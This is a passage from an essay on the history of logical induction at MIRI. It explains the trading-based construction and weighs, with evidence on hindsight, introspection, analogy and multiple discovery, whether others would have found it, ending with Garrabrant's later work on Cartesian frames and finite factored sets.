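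One example trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". If the prices differ by 10 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of the cheaper sentence and sells a tenth of a share of the other. At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it pays 4 cents, receives 5, and keeps a cent whether or not A is true. Its orders shrink to zero as the two prices converge.

This trader has no basis for assigning a probability to A. In an ordinary combination of experts it would have to state one anyway, so it would soon lose its influence, and the method would lose the one thing it contributed. An average of predictions reliably obeys a logical rule only if every expert with any weight obeys it, so the method needs an expert that gets all the logic and all the frequencies right, whereas a method based on traders needs only one trader for each rule.

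Garrabrant had some reason to move in this direction. His attempt in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* to adapt Solomonoff's method had failed even on the statistical half of the problem. By his own account, the experts in his November 2015 algorithm had access to the overall probabilities and could abstain. A team that knew only the standard literature could have missed the remaining step of allowing bettors without beliefs about the event, since the bettors in the 2012 work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock all had to have them.

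However, the two parts of step 2 are not equally important. An expert needs access to the prices to find a contradiction in them, but it could still make predictions if it were allowed to copy the market's prices for everything it has no information about.

### The sentence about its own price

When traders can see the prices, prices and orders depend on each other. This circularity is clearest with the sentence "my price today is below 0.5", the counterpart of Dawid's event. Logicians can construct such sentences by the method Gödel used for a sentence about its own unprovability. Suppose one trader switches abruptly, buying one share at any price below 0.5 and selling one otherwise. Another shifts gradually, buying one share at 0.49 or less, selling one at 0.51 or more, and trading proportionally less in between.

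| Price | The sentence is | Gain of the abrupt trader | Gain of the gradual trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | True | 51 cents | 51 cents |
| 0.495 | True | 50.5 cents | 25.25 cents |
| 0.50 | False | 50 cents | Nothing |
| 0.505 | False | 50.5 cents | 25.25 cents |
| 0.51 | False | 51 cents | 51 cents |

The abrupt trader makes at least 50 cents a day at every price, so no market can satisfy the criterion if such traders are allowed. The gradual trader places no order at 0.5, so the market can set that price every day without losing anything. Continuity in effect limits how precisely traders see prices, since a tiny change in a price can only change an order slightly.

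The same thing happens with other thresholds. For a sequence of sentences that each say "my price today is below 0.8", the price approaches 0.8, and the share of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 per cent. The price is so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

Real traders place orders for many sentences at once, and an order for one may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It applies to any continuous function that takes each point of a cube to a point of the same cube, and it guarantees that at least one point stays where it is. Here each point is a full list of prices, and the function changes every price by this rule:

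new price = old price + number of shares ordered, but never below 0 or above 1.

Adding a price to a number of shares is odd, as they admit, but it works. If a price doesn't change under this rule, the trader is either ordering nothing, buying at a full dollar or selling for nothing, and none of these can make a profit, whatever is true. A computer can't usually find the exact fixed point, but it can try one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. The trader's total gain by any day is then less than a dollar.

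Of the five steps, continuity is one of the least likely to have been missed. Garrabrant and colleagues say that something like it is strictly necessary if the market is to have accurate beliefs about itself, so anyone attempting the proof would have run into the problem. Forecasting theorists had published the solution more than a decade earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest two variants, one that lets a trader accept a range of possible trades at a critical price and one that hides the prices and lets traders sample random truth values from them. A team was more likely to be deterred by the paradox before starting than to get stuck on it later.

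### Bets that nobody may ever settle

The obvious alternative to step 4 is to count winnings only when a bet is settled, as in Vovk's game, but this fails for sentences the axioms can't settle.

Another natural rule, and the usual one for a portfolio of shares, is to value holdings at current prices. This would measure a trader's success by the same prices it is betting against. If a theorem's price is stuck at 90 cents, a trader who has bought 1,000 shares at that price has holdings worth exactly what it paid, so it would never show a profit.

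Valuing the holdings in every open world avoids both problems, provided that an algorithm can tell which worlds are open. No program can decide in general whether a collection of sentences is consistent with arithmetic, but the definition of an open world does not require this consistency. A world in which the same digit of pi is both a 3 and a 4 stays open until the process releases a theorem that rules it out. A team that insisted on fully consistent worlds could not have turned its definition, however elegant, into an algorithm.

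Even a team that thought of open worlds might have defined exploitation differently. Suppose the axioms can't settle a sentence, but its price sinks towards zero. A trader buys a share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. The shares will never pay out. But the sentence is true in some open world, where the trader's wealth has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market. This is how Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor never becomes certain without a proof.

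A more cautious team might have counted only the gains a trader has in every open world. The two traders that punish incoherent limits and wrong frequencies would pass this stricter test, so the criterion would still have achieved both of Garrabrant's original aims. But the trader with the cheap shares would fail, because its shares are worthless in any world where the sentence is false. A reasoner could then treat the negation of an unsettled sentence as an extra axiom, and no trader could punish it. The team's criterion would not have implied requirements 6, 7 and 8 in the list of seventeen, which cover dogmatism and the match with Solomonoff's predictor. The same construction would still have produced an algorithm that meets them, because it limits the combined trader's gains in every world. The team could have noticed these extra properties later and strengthened its definition.

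How easily a team might have missed step 4 depends on its background. Philosophers who worked with Dutch books were used to checking every possible outcome, and Hacking's rule about implications comes close to the idea of a set of worlds that shrinks as theorems are proved. Forecasting theorists usually learn the outcome after each round, so they had less reason to think of this step. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had just been working on long delays, which probably drew their attention to unsettled bets, but their method for delays assumed that every answer would come eventually.

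### Merging the traders

Step 5 combines the traders into one, because the market has to withstand infinitely many of them and the fixed-point argument handles only one at a time. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial and stops the program when its running time exceeds the polynomial. Every efficient trader appears on this list, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the trick standard.

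Adding up all the traders' orders isn't enough. If one trader gains a cent a day and another loses two, their combined orders lose a cent a day. A market could keep the combination from ever exploiting it and still be exploited by the first trader.

The algorithm therefore gives every trader a budget. It reduces any order that could take the trader's losses past the budget in some open world, and stops the trader from trading if its losses have already reached the budget. A good trader may lose money at first, and the amount isn't known in advance, so the algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It divides the orders of trader number k with a budget of b dollars by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The possible losses of all the copies then add up to at most $2.

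Suppose trader number 3 could exploit the market without ever being four dollars down. The combined trader includes the copy with a $4 budget at 1/128 of its full size. Since 1/128 of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, and the other copies can lose only two dollars between them, the combined trader would exploit the market too. But the market sets its prices so that the combined trader gains less than a dollar, so no trader on the list can exploit it.

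The budgets are also the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process; the part that sets prices does not use theorems. When a new theorem rules out some worlds, traders that bet the right way have less to lose in the worlds that remain, so they can place larger orders, which move the prices. Another team would probably have put the theorems into the prices directly, but that would only have been a different design. Weighted mixtures of all programs go back to Solomonoff, and any competent theorist who had reached this point could have built one.

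### A route through reflective oracles

Taylor's suggestion on the day of the discovery came from a device that MIRI had made public ten months earlier. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) explains why modelling the players and their surroundings as computer programs fails. If one program could always predict another, the second could run the same prediction and do the opposite. The sentence about its own price causes trouble for the same kind of reason.

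A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" It has to answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always giving the same answer makes the oracle wrong, because the program never outputs 1 if the answer is always yes and always outputs 1 if the answer is always no. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to toss a coin. The gradual trader's price of 0.5 solves the same problem.

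The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* describes the usual existence proof, which finds a fixed point in a space of potential oracles. Each point in that space gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. The proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that jump, as long as every value in the gap is allowed at the jump.

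Since Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's, someone could conceivably have first derived logical induction from reflective oracles. The most direct attempt, which keeps the traders unchanged and lets them query an oracle for approximate prices, produces nothing new. A later theory, oracle induction, rebuilds the algorithm from scratch.

In oracle induction, a world is a long string of zeros and ones, and the market is a probability distribution over such strings. The algorithm draws a program and a budget at random, with large budgets exponentially less likely. The program outputs a claim about the string, and the algorithm returns the market's distribution conditional on that claim. If the program takes too long, outputs an impossible claim or may be over budget, the algorithm returns the market's distribution unchanged. The market is defined as the average of these returned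 distributions, apart from a tiny share spread evenly over all strings. This definition is circular, and the reflective oracle makes it possible.

The experts in this theory do assign probabilities, but they need to know very little. Each one spreads a dollar over the possible strings and receives, in dollars, the probability it gave the true string divided by the market's probability for that string. An expert that copies the market exactly therefore always gets its dollar back. Suppose the market gives a claim a 25 per cent chance, and an expert uses the market's probabilities conditional on that claim. It gets four dollars if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, the same as if it had bought four shares at 25 cents. If the claim is a theorem and the market gives it only 90 per cent, an expert using the same method gains about 11 cents on its dollar in every open world.

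No trader within the time limit can exploit the new algorithm's market. Almost all the traders in the original proofs have an equivalent in that market, because they never risk more than a dollar in a day. Two of the proofs use traders that would need adapting. It was only a conjecture that they can be adapted, and hence that the algorithm has all the attractive properties of a logical inductor.

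But the derivation depended heavily on knowing the answer. It reuses the original budgets and the original definition of exploitation, including open worlds. Its three main theorems follow the original proof, from budgeted traders to a combined trader to a market that the combined trader can't beat. Steps 1, 4 and 5 therefore came from the finished theory, and only steps 2 and 3 came from the oracle.

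In Garrabrant's algorithm from November 2015, an expert could already copy the average. Letting the expert copy the average on the assumption that some theorem is true would have been a small addition, and it would have brought logic into a method that already handled frequencies. Somebody at MIRI could have tried this in the spring of 2016 without thinking of a market. They might have ended up with an algorithm that handled both logic and frequencies, but without a general criterion to explain why it worked. This speculation makes the February insight look less indispensable to MIRI, but hardly to anyone else, since few people elsewhere knew about reflective oracles.

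### How easily each step could have been missed

Multiplying a small chance for each of the five steps would wrongly treat them as separate pieces of luck. Anyone who wanted prices that no trader could beat, and let the traders see those prices, would have run into the circularity that continuity resolves. Merging the traders is a routine way to handle all of them at once. Most of the difficulty lay in wanting a single standard for both logic and frequencies, and in finding a fair way to judge bets that may never be settled.

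| Step | How easily missed | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inexploitability as the only requirement | Easily | The ingredients were old, but nobody had used them to join the two aims. Squared error might have served instead, but many researchers were asking different questions. |
| 2. Trading against visible prices | Fairly easily | Published betting experts still had to have beliefs about events. Experts that copy the market and revise it would also have worked, and Garrabrant was halfway there in November 2015. |
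| 3. Continuous trades | Hardly | The sentence about its own price forces the issue, and both forecasting theorists and MIRI had published solutions. |
| 4. Valuing holdings in every open world | Easily by forecasting theorists, less so by philosophers | Forecasters usually see every bet settled. Dutch books already require checking every outcome, but a team might have counted only guaranteed gains. |
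| 5. Listing, limiting and merging the traders | Hardly | The listing trick and weighted mixtures were standard. The budgets take some care, but the need for them is obvious once one trader's losses can hide another's gains. |

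## What experiments and statistics say about discovery in general

Anyone who asks today how easily another team could have missed a step of logical induction already knows that step. Psychologists have measured how such knowledge affects people's judgement of the past, and how well people can explain their own ideas. Sociologists have counted how often several people make the same discovery. None of them studied a theorem like this one, so their numbers are at best a rough guide to its discovery.

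### Judging the past when the outcome is known

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff randomly assigned students in Israel to read different versions of a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those whose version ended with a sentence saying that the British had won were asked how likely that had been in light of the passage, and their average was 57 per cent. Students falsely told that the Gurkas had won gave a Gurka victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who weren't told the outcome.

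Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events that included a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, reporting an outcome raised the average probability people gave it, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the conflict between the British and the Gurkas mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1.

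Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students were asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students had to guess other students' answers. Those who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to people who didn't, by 8.7 points on average.

The third experiment is the closest to the question of rivals, because anyone who says a forecasting theorist could have found logical induction in 2008 is guessing how things looked to somebody who didn't know the answer. Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If the same factor applied here, someone who now thinks it was an even bet that another group would soon have found the theorem should lower that to about one in three. The correction can't be precise, since the factor varied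 from 1.2 to 3.5 even within his experiments, and there is no correct probability for a single war or theorem.

Hindsight should also affect how we read the participants' recollections. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Critch's memory of being surprised runs against this tendency, so it deserves more trust than a claim to have seen the result coming, although surprise also makes a talk more interesting, which is a reason to exaggerate it. Several groups separately found versions of the continuity step. That evidence doesn't depend on how obvious the step looks afterwards, which is useful because hindsight might be expected to mislead most there.

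The effect is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The catalogue records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Both also looked at symptoms of depression, so they may not be independent. A companion entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records a successful replication of a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on hindsight about research results. That replication had 608 participants and found an effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

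Garrabrant and colleagues wrote down their question in advance, in October 2015, but this may not have protected them from hindsight bias. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested a similar precaution among scientists and found no connection between preregistration and the bias. The psychologist Mark Rubin reports in a newsletter, *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, that among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, those who had registered their plans beforehand found their results just as expected as those who hadn't, with a correlation of −0.01. Blank and his colleagues suspect that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is. The study measured only how expected the results seemed afterwards, so it can't show whether either group was right. For logical induction, the October preprint is useful because other people can check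 it, whether or not it reduced its authors' own hindsight bias.

### What people can report about their own thinking

Garrabrant's walk to work resembles a famous episode recalled by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. As he stepped onto an omnibus, Poincaré suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people know what they think but have little or no direct access to what caused them to think it. They quote Poincaré as one of many creative people who describe themselves almost as bystanders to their own ideas.

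Their best evidence about problem solving comes from an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and the task was to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, and Maier then asked how they had got the idea. One, a psychology professor, described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

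Some of those who mention a hint may only be guessing. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson then ran their own studies. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide, and across eight such pairs the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect, but the number who agreed had little relation to the number who had been influenced.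 For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one the number who did was 244 per cent of the estimated number affected.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked for a cause name whatever seems plausible. They are right when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, report a later test that used a trick called choice blindness. The experimenter asks people to choose between two things, secretly swaps them, and asks people to explain a choice they didn't make. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences in wording between these explanations and those people gave for real choices.

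This is a reason to separate what Garrabrant says he thought that morning, which he is well placed to report, from what gave him the idea of the gambler. Neither his silence nor a confident answer would settle much about the cause. The 2016 paper calls Dutch-book arguments a key inspiration. They may have been, but they are also what any educated person would name if asked why a theory of probability has gamblers in it. A half-remembered page on betting strategies in a textbook on randomness is a less obvious cause, and easier to leave out. Garrabrant's failure to mention Ville or Schnorr is therefore weak evidence that their idea didn't reach him.

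The experiments don't justify dismissing his account. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. They accept that a hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, so a student who named another reason might also have been right. Critics replied that people do have access to some causes of their behaviour, and that the useful question is when they do. A mathematician who has struggled with a problem for ten months also has much more to remember than a student naming a detergent.

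### A discovery on tape

Kevin Dunbar avoided the problem of memory by observing scientists as they worked. *How scientists think* reports on the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories, where he recorded the weekly meetings and interviewed the researchers before and after them. In one laboratory, he recorded the group making a discovery.

A postdoctoral researcher was studying two kinds of immune cells, one that causes disease in the heart and one that causes disease in the joints. He expected each kind to go to its own organ, but he found both kinds in both places. The director asked how that could happen, and then what the two kinds had in common. The researcher drew an analogy with a colleague's experiments, and others added their own inferences. By the end the group had replaced one mechanism with two, one that lets the cells into an organ and another that starts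 the disease. Everybody realised what had happened and shouted with excitement.

One week later, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the analogies, or that the group had worked out the explanation together. This is a single case, but Dunbar found more generally that scientists he interviewed after a meeting rarely remembered the analogies used in it. Their notebooks and papers also left out many of the steps.

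Colleagues played a large part in the reasoning at an HIV laboratory that Dunbar studied. About 30 per cent of the inferences he studied there drew on more than one person. At one talk, the speaker drew eleven general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them.

Garrabrant's history is more complete than the researcher's memory, since it credits Taylor's suggestion, but it leaves out two of the five authors. If MIRI was like Dunbar's laboratories, conversations at the office and at the Berkeley seminar contributed steps that nobody can now recover. The discovery would then have depended more on the group around him, and less on one man's thought on one morning, than his account suggests. This remains a suspicion, because nobody recorded MIRI's meetings as Dunbar recorded the biologists'.

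Dunbar also counted the analogies the scientists used in 16 meetings. Of the 99 he found, 40 compared things within the same organism and 57 compared different organisms. Only two came from outside biology, and both were used to explain a point, not to suggest a hypothesis. Of the 40 within one organism, 22 were to experiments the same laboratory had already done. Taylor's suggestion on the day of the discovery fits this pattern well, because it took an argument from another MIRI project.

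These were four successful laboratories in a subject with shared data, and the biologists could search a database for genes similar to theirs. Mathematicians have no comparable way to look up a theorem by its structure, so it may be harder for them to notice that someone in another field has already solved part of their problem.

### Knowing a method and noticing that it applies

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a problem in which a doctor must use rays to destroy a stomach tumour that can't be operated on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, both with prompting.

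In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave some students a story to read before they tried the medical problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. In the first experiment, ten students read this story and were told it might help with the problem. All ten found the solution with several rays, while none of the ten students without a story did. Other groups read stories in which the general took an unguarded road or dug a tunnel, and those students mostly proposed sending the rays down the throat or cutting a path to the tumour.

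That experiment showed that people can use an analogy when somebody points it out. In later experiments Gick and Holyoak left out the hint, and far fewer students used the story. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise the results of this line of work:

| What people had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| The medical problem alone | About 10 per cent |
| The general's story first, with no hint | About 30 per cent |
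| The story, then a hint to use it | About 80 per cent |

Knowing the story and being told to use it raised the share of people who solved the medical problem by about 70 percentage points, but knowing the story alone raised it by only 20. Without the instruction, most people who knew the story didn't notice that it contained what they needed. They still had this difficulty when they read the story between two attempts at the problem, when they already knew what they were looking for.

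A forecasting theorist in 2008 was in some ways like a student who had the story but no hint. The theorist was worse off, though, because the student had at least been given the medical problem. Garrabrant had a problem but needed a method. Kosoy had both the theorem and the forecasting literature, so she was closer to the students with a hint, and she soon made the connection.

People can miss an easy step for a long time if they have no reason to look for it, so the eleven years between the forecasting papers and the theorem don't show that the remaining steps were hard.

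There are reasons not to apply the percentages themselves to researchers. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that most such studies present the problem immediately after the story. A researcher may have read the relevant paper years earlier, which would make 30 per cent too high. On the other hand, the students had only one session and no training in medicine or war. Students often seem to rely on superficial resemblances, but Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, found that scientists at laboratory meetings frequently used analogies based on structure. A specialist might see at once that a theorem about rain applies to any yes-or-no question.

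The number of people who know both subjects matters more than the exact chance that any one of them notices the connection. If ten such people each had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one would is about 97 per cent. With two people it is 51 per cent. Before 2016 very few people seem to have known both betting theory and the problem of logical uncertainty well, so all of them could easily have missed the connection.

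### Counting discoveries that several people made

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They took this to suggest that inventions come when a culture is ready for them. In 1961 Robert Merton described a study of 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more. The independent discoveries fell within a single year in only about a fifth of the cases, and were spread over ten years or more in about a third. So even if someone else would have discovered logical induction, they could have done so a decade later.

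Ogburn, Thomas and Merton listed only discoveries with several finders, so we can't use their totals to estimate what share of all discoveries would have happened anyway. The recent count by Li, Lin and Wu uses far more papers, but it also starts from cases with at least two finders.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance alone could produce lists like these. Suppose many people work on a problem and each has a small, independent chance of solving it. The number who succeed then follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events, which has one unknown, the average number of discoverers m. Under that formula, cases with three discoverers should be m/3 times as common as cases with two. Merton's 51 and 179 give an m of about 0.85, and Simonton's estimate from a longer list was about 0.8. Here is what the formula predicts for that value and for two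 others:

| Average number of discoverers (m) | Nobody finds it | One person does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 44.9% | 35.9% | 19.1% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% |

If the model's mean is 0.8 discoverers per potential discovery, about two thirds of the discoveries that anyone makes have a single discoverer. We would therefore expect logical induction to have only one discoverer even if it was an ordinary discovery. Having only one also does not show that the discoverer was indispensable. People in the model succeed independently, so if one of many were removed, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one of the others would find the same thing.

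But it would be a mistake to quote that 55 per cent for logical induction, because m depends on how many people are trying. The lists can't correct for this because, as the table shows, a problem with an m of 2 is over a hundred times as likely to produce a multiple discovery as one with an m of 0.1. The lists therefore consist mostly of discoveries from crowded fields and include very few problems that almost nobody worked on, whether or not anybody would eventually have solved them. Garrabrant and Demski were almost alone in pursuing their version of the problem, so an m near 0.1 seems at least as plausible as 0.8, and it would cut the chance of another discoverer to about 10 per cent.

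Merton argued that apparent singletons are often multiples cut short, since a scientist who sees a rival's paper usually drops the project and leaves no trace. This certainly happens, and MIRI's paper could have had that effect. But if missing evidence counts as support, any discovery can look inevitable. Merton's argument therefore needs independent evidence that such rivals existed, and for logical induction the best evidence is Kosoy's work.

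The count of independent discoveries also depends on how broadly one describes the discovery. At least five separate groups of people discovered "a way to choose probabilities that pass a given test, whatever happens", but only one discovered "a computable assignment of probabilities to all logical sentences that no polynomial-time trader can exploit".

### Changing as little as possible

Historians have a rule for limiting speculation about what would have happened otherwise, which is to change as little of the record as possible. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin call it the minimal-rewrite rule in a 1996 collection on counterfactuals in world politics. The historian alters one event that could easily have gone differently, keeps everything before it, and makes sure the altered event is compatible with whatever remains.

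Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013) applies the method to science. Bowler imagines that Charles Darwin fell overboard from the *Beagle* as a young man, and asks what the other naturalists of the period would have done with the interests and evidence they had. Alfred Russel Wallace also thought of natural selection, but he lacked Darwin's standing and his mass of evidence. Bowler therefore argues that biologists would have accepted evolution in other forms first and natural selection only much later. One can dispute this conclusion, but the book shows that after naming a second person who had the idea, one still has to work out what that person was likely to do next and who would have listened.

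The smallest change to the history of logical induction is that Garrabrant thinks about something else on that February morning. He still works at MIRI, has an algorithm that is halfway to the answer, and has Taylor to talk to. He or a colleague then probably finds some version of the result within months or a few years, so the timing of the thought made little difference.

A slightly larger change is to suppose that Garrabrant had stopped working on the problem in January 2016. Demski, Taylor and Kosoy would all still have been active and able to read the October preprint. It is much harder to say whether one of them would have taken up its open questions, but this is at least a definite question about a few known people. The scenario requires no new coincidence, such as a forecasting theorist happening to read Gaifman.

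Removing Garrabrant in 2013 is a different experiment, because it also removes the Benford test, which he proposed, along with the preprint and the difficulty of reconciling the test with limit coherence. Another researcher would first have had to want a precise version of the demand about statistical patterns. People who argue that the solution was within reach usually hold the problem fixed, but the rule doesn't allow that for any date before August 2014.

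## Later attempts to repeat the success

Imagining the discovery without Garrabrant can't show whether his way of working would succeed on a different problem. Since 2016, he and his colleagues have tried several other problems, and other researchers have tried to extend the theorem. If the method mattered more than luck, some of this work should have produced another condition like the logical induction criterion, which is short to state and implies many properties that people already wanted.

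### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020) asked in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* where an agent ends and its environment begins. Researchers usually fix that boundary in advance, with observations coming in across it and actions going out. Garrabrant wanted to derive the boundary, along with observation, action and time, from something simpler.

A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is a choice open to the agent, each column is a way the environment might be, and each cell is the world that results. Suppose the columns are rain and sun, and the rows are carrying an umbrella and not carrying one. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because one row guarantees it and the other rules it out, whatever the weather. If the agent can look outside first, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it's sunny". Under Garrabrant's definition, an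 agent observes rain if, for any two of its rows, it also has a row that matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't.

He then proves that in any table with at least one column, an agent can't control what it observes. Suppose it could both control and observe some fact, with row A making the fact true and row B making it false. Because the agent observes the fact, there would also have to be a row that copies B where the fact is true and A where it is false. Under that row, the fact would be false if it were true and true if it were false. The sentence about its own price leads to the same contradiction, which logical induction avoids by settling on a price between 0 and 1.

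Later posts in the series give eight definitions of observing and prove them equivalent. This is some evidence that the concept is natural, as getting ten properties from two was for logical induction. But there was no agreed list of what a theory of agents had to achieve, so it is harder to tell whether Garrabrant had solved a problem or found a better way to describe it.

He says he developed the ideas slowly over about a year, and he thanks Critch, Benson-Tilsen, Soares, Demski and Eisenstat, among others, for conversations. As he says at the outset, the frames are mathematically the same as Chu spaces, which mathematicians already knew, but the interpretation was new.

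Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, devoted an issue of his Alignment Newsletter to the theory. He thought it was the first nice formal account of where to draw the line around an agent, but he warned readers not to expect a result showing how to find agents inside a neural network. Ben Pace, reviewing the year's posts on LessWrong, gave it a vote of +9, mainly because it had changed how he thought about his own life. He hadn't understood the idea at all the first few times he read the mathematics. Garrabrant had hoped that a decent-sized group would come to use the frames as readily as the older model of agents. By the end of 2020 he was already asking what was missing from them.

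### Finite factored sets

In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), Garrabrant describes how the next theory arose. A Cartesian frame starts from a function that combines the agent's choice with the environment's. Garrabrant came to feel that this function should follow from something more basic, in particular from the fact that one can change the agent's choice without changing the environment's. He kept asking what made the two choices independent.

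His answer was to split a set of possibilities the way coordinates split a plane. Two coin tosses have four possible results. The questions "What did the first coin show?" and "What did the second coin show?" factorize this set, because every combination of answers is possible and each combination picks out exactly one result. Either question paired with "Do the coins match?" also factorizes the set. The single question "Which of the four results was it?" counts too, so a set of four has four factorizations.

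Garrabrant worked out the number of factorizations for sets of other sizes and looked for the sequence in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists about 300,000. It wasn't there, and he was "pretty blown away". He told Filan that he isn't particularly scholarly and finds it hard to work out what other people have done, so he valued a test that didn't depend on his reading. The test is easy and clever, although it would miss anyone who had studied the same structure without counting it.

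He wanted the new theory to handle causes at several levels of detail. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causes as a graph of arrows between variables, from which researchers can read off which variables are independent. This method fails when one variable is a summary of others. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that applies to a gas. Let X be the energies of all the gas's particles, Y their average, and Z a slightly inaccurate measurement of that average. Once you know Y, learning X doesn't help you predict Z. Learning Y doesn't help if you already know X, because you could have calculated Y yourself. In one of Pearl's graphs, these two facts together would imply that Z is unrelated to X and Y. But Z is a measurement of Y, so no graph can show exactly the independences that hold.

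In the new theory every variable has a history, which is the set of basic factors it depends on, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. If the factors are the two coins, the history of "Do the coins match?" contains both, so it overlaps with the history of the first coin. When the second coin is fair, the chance of a match is 50 per cent whatever the first coin shows. But if the second coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a match is 60 per cent after a head and 40 per cent after a tail. Learning something can enlarge a history, as when learning that the coins match adds the second coin to the first coin's history. The main theorem is that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent for all possible odds of the factors. An earlier theorem of this kind, for Pearl's graphs, follows from the new one, which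 also covers averages, totals and anything else calculated from the variables.

Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets comes closest to a second success. As in 2016, the usual tools could not meet two reasonable demands at once. Here the demands were that a graph show only real independences and that it show all of them. A single condition now does a similar job for variables at every level. But the work generalizes an existing theorem, whereas in 2016 there was no accepted solution to generalize, and it covers only finite sets so far. Garrabrant also reached it differently, by questioning a theory that seemed "not quite philosophically right" rather than by starting from a failure on a concrete test like the Benford test.

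The later work attracted interest. *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk transcript (Garrabrant 2021), drew 95 comments, and the forum's editors promoted it. In *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary*, Ramana Kumar says he was checking the results with HOL, a computer proof system, as he had for Cartesian frames. Two philosophers rewrote the Cartesian frames paper for their own field. The full paper on factored spaces appeared three and a half years after the talk, with co-authors in Amsterdam and Frankfurt as well as at MIRI.

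### MIRI's own record

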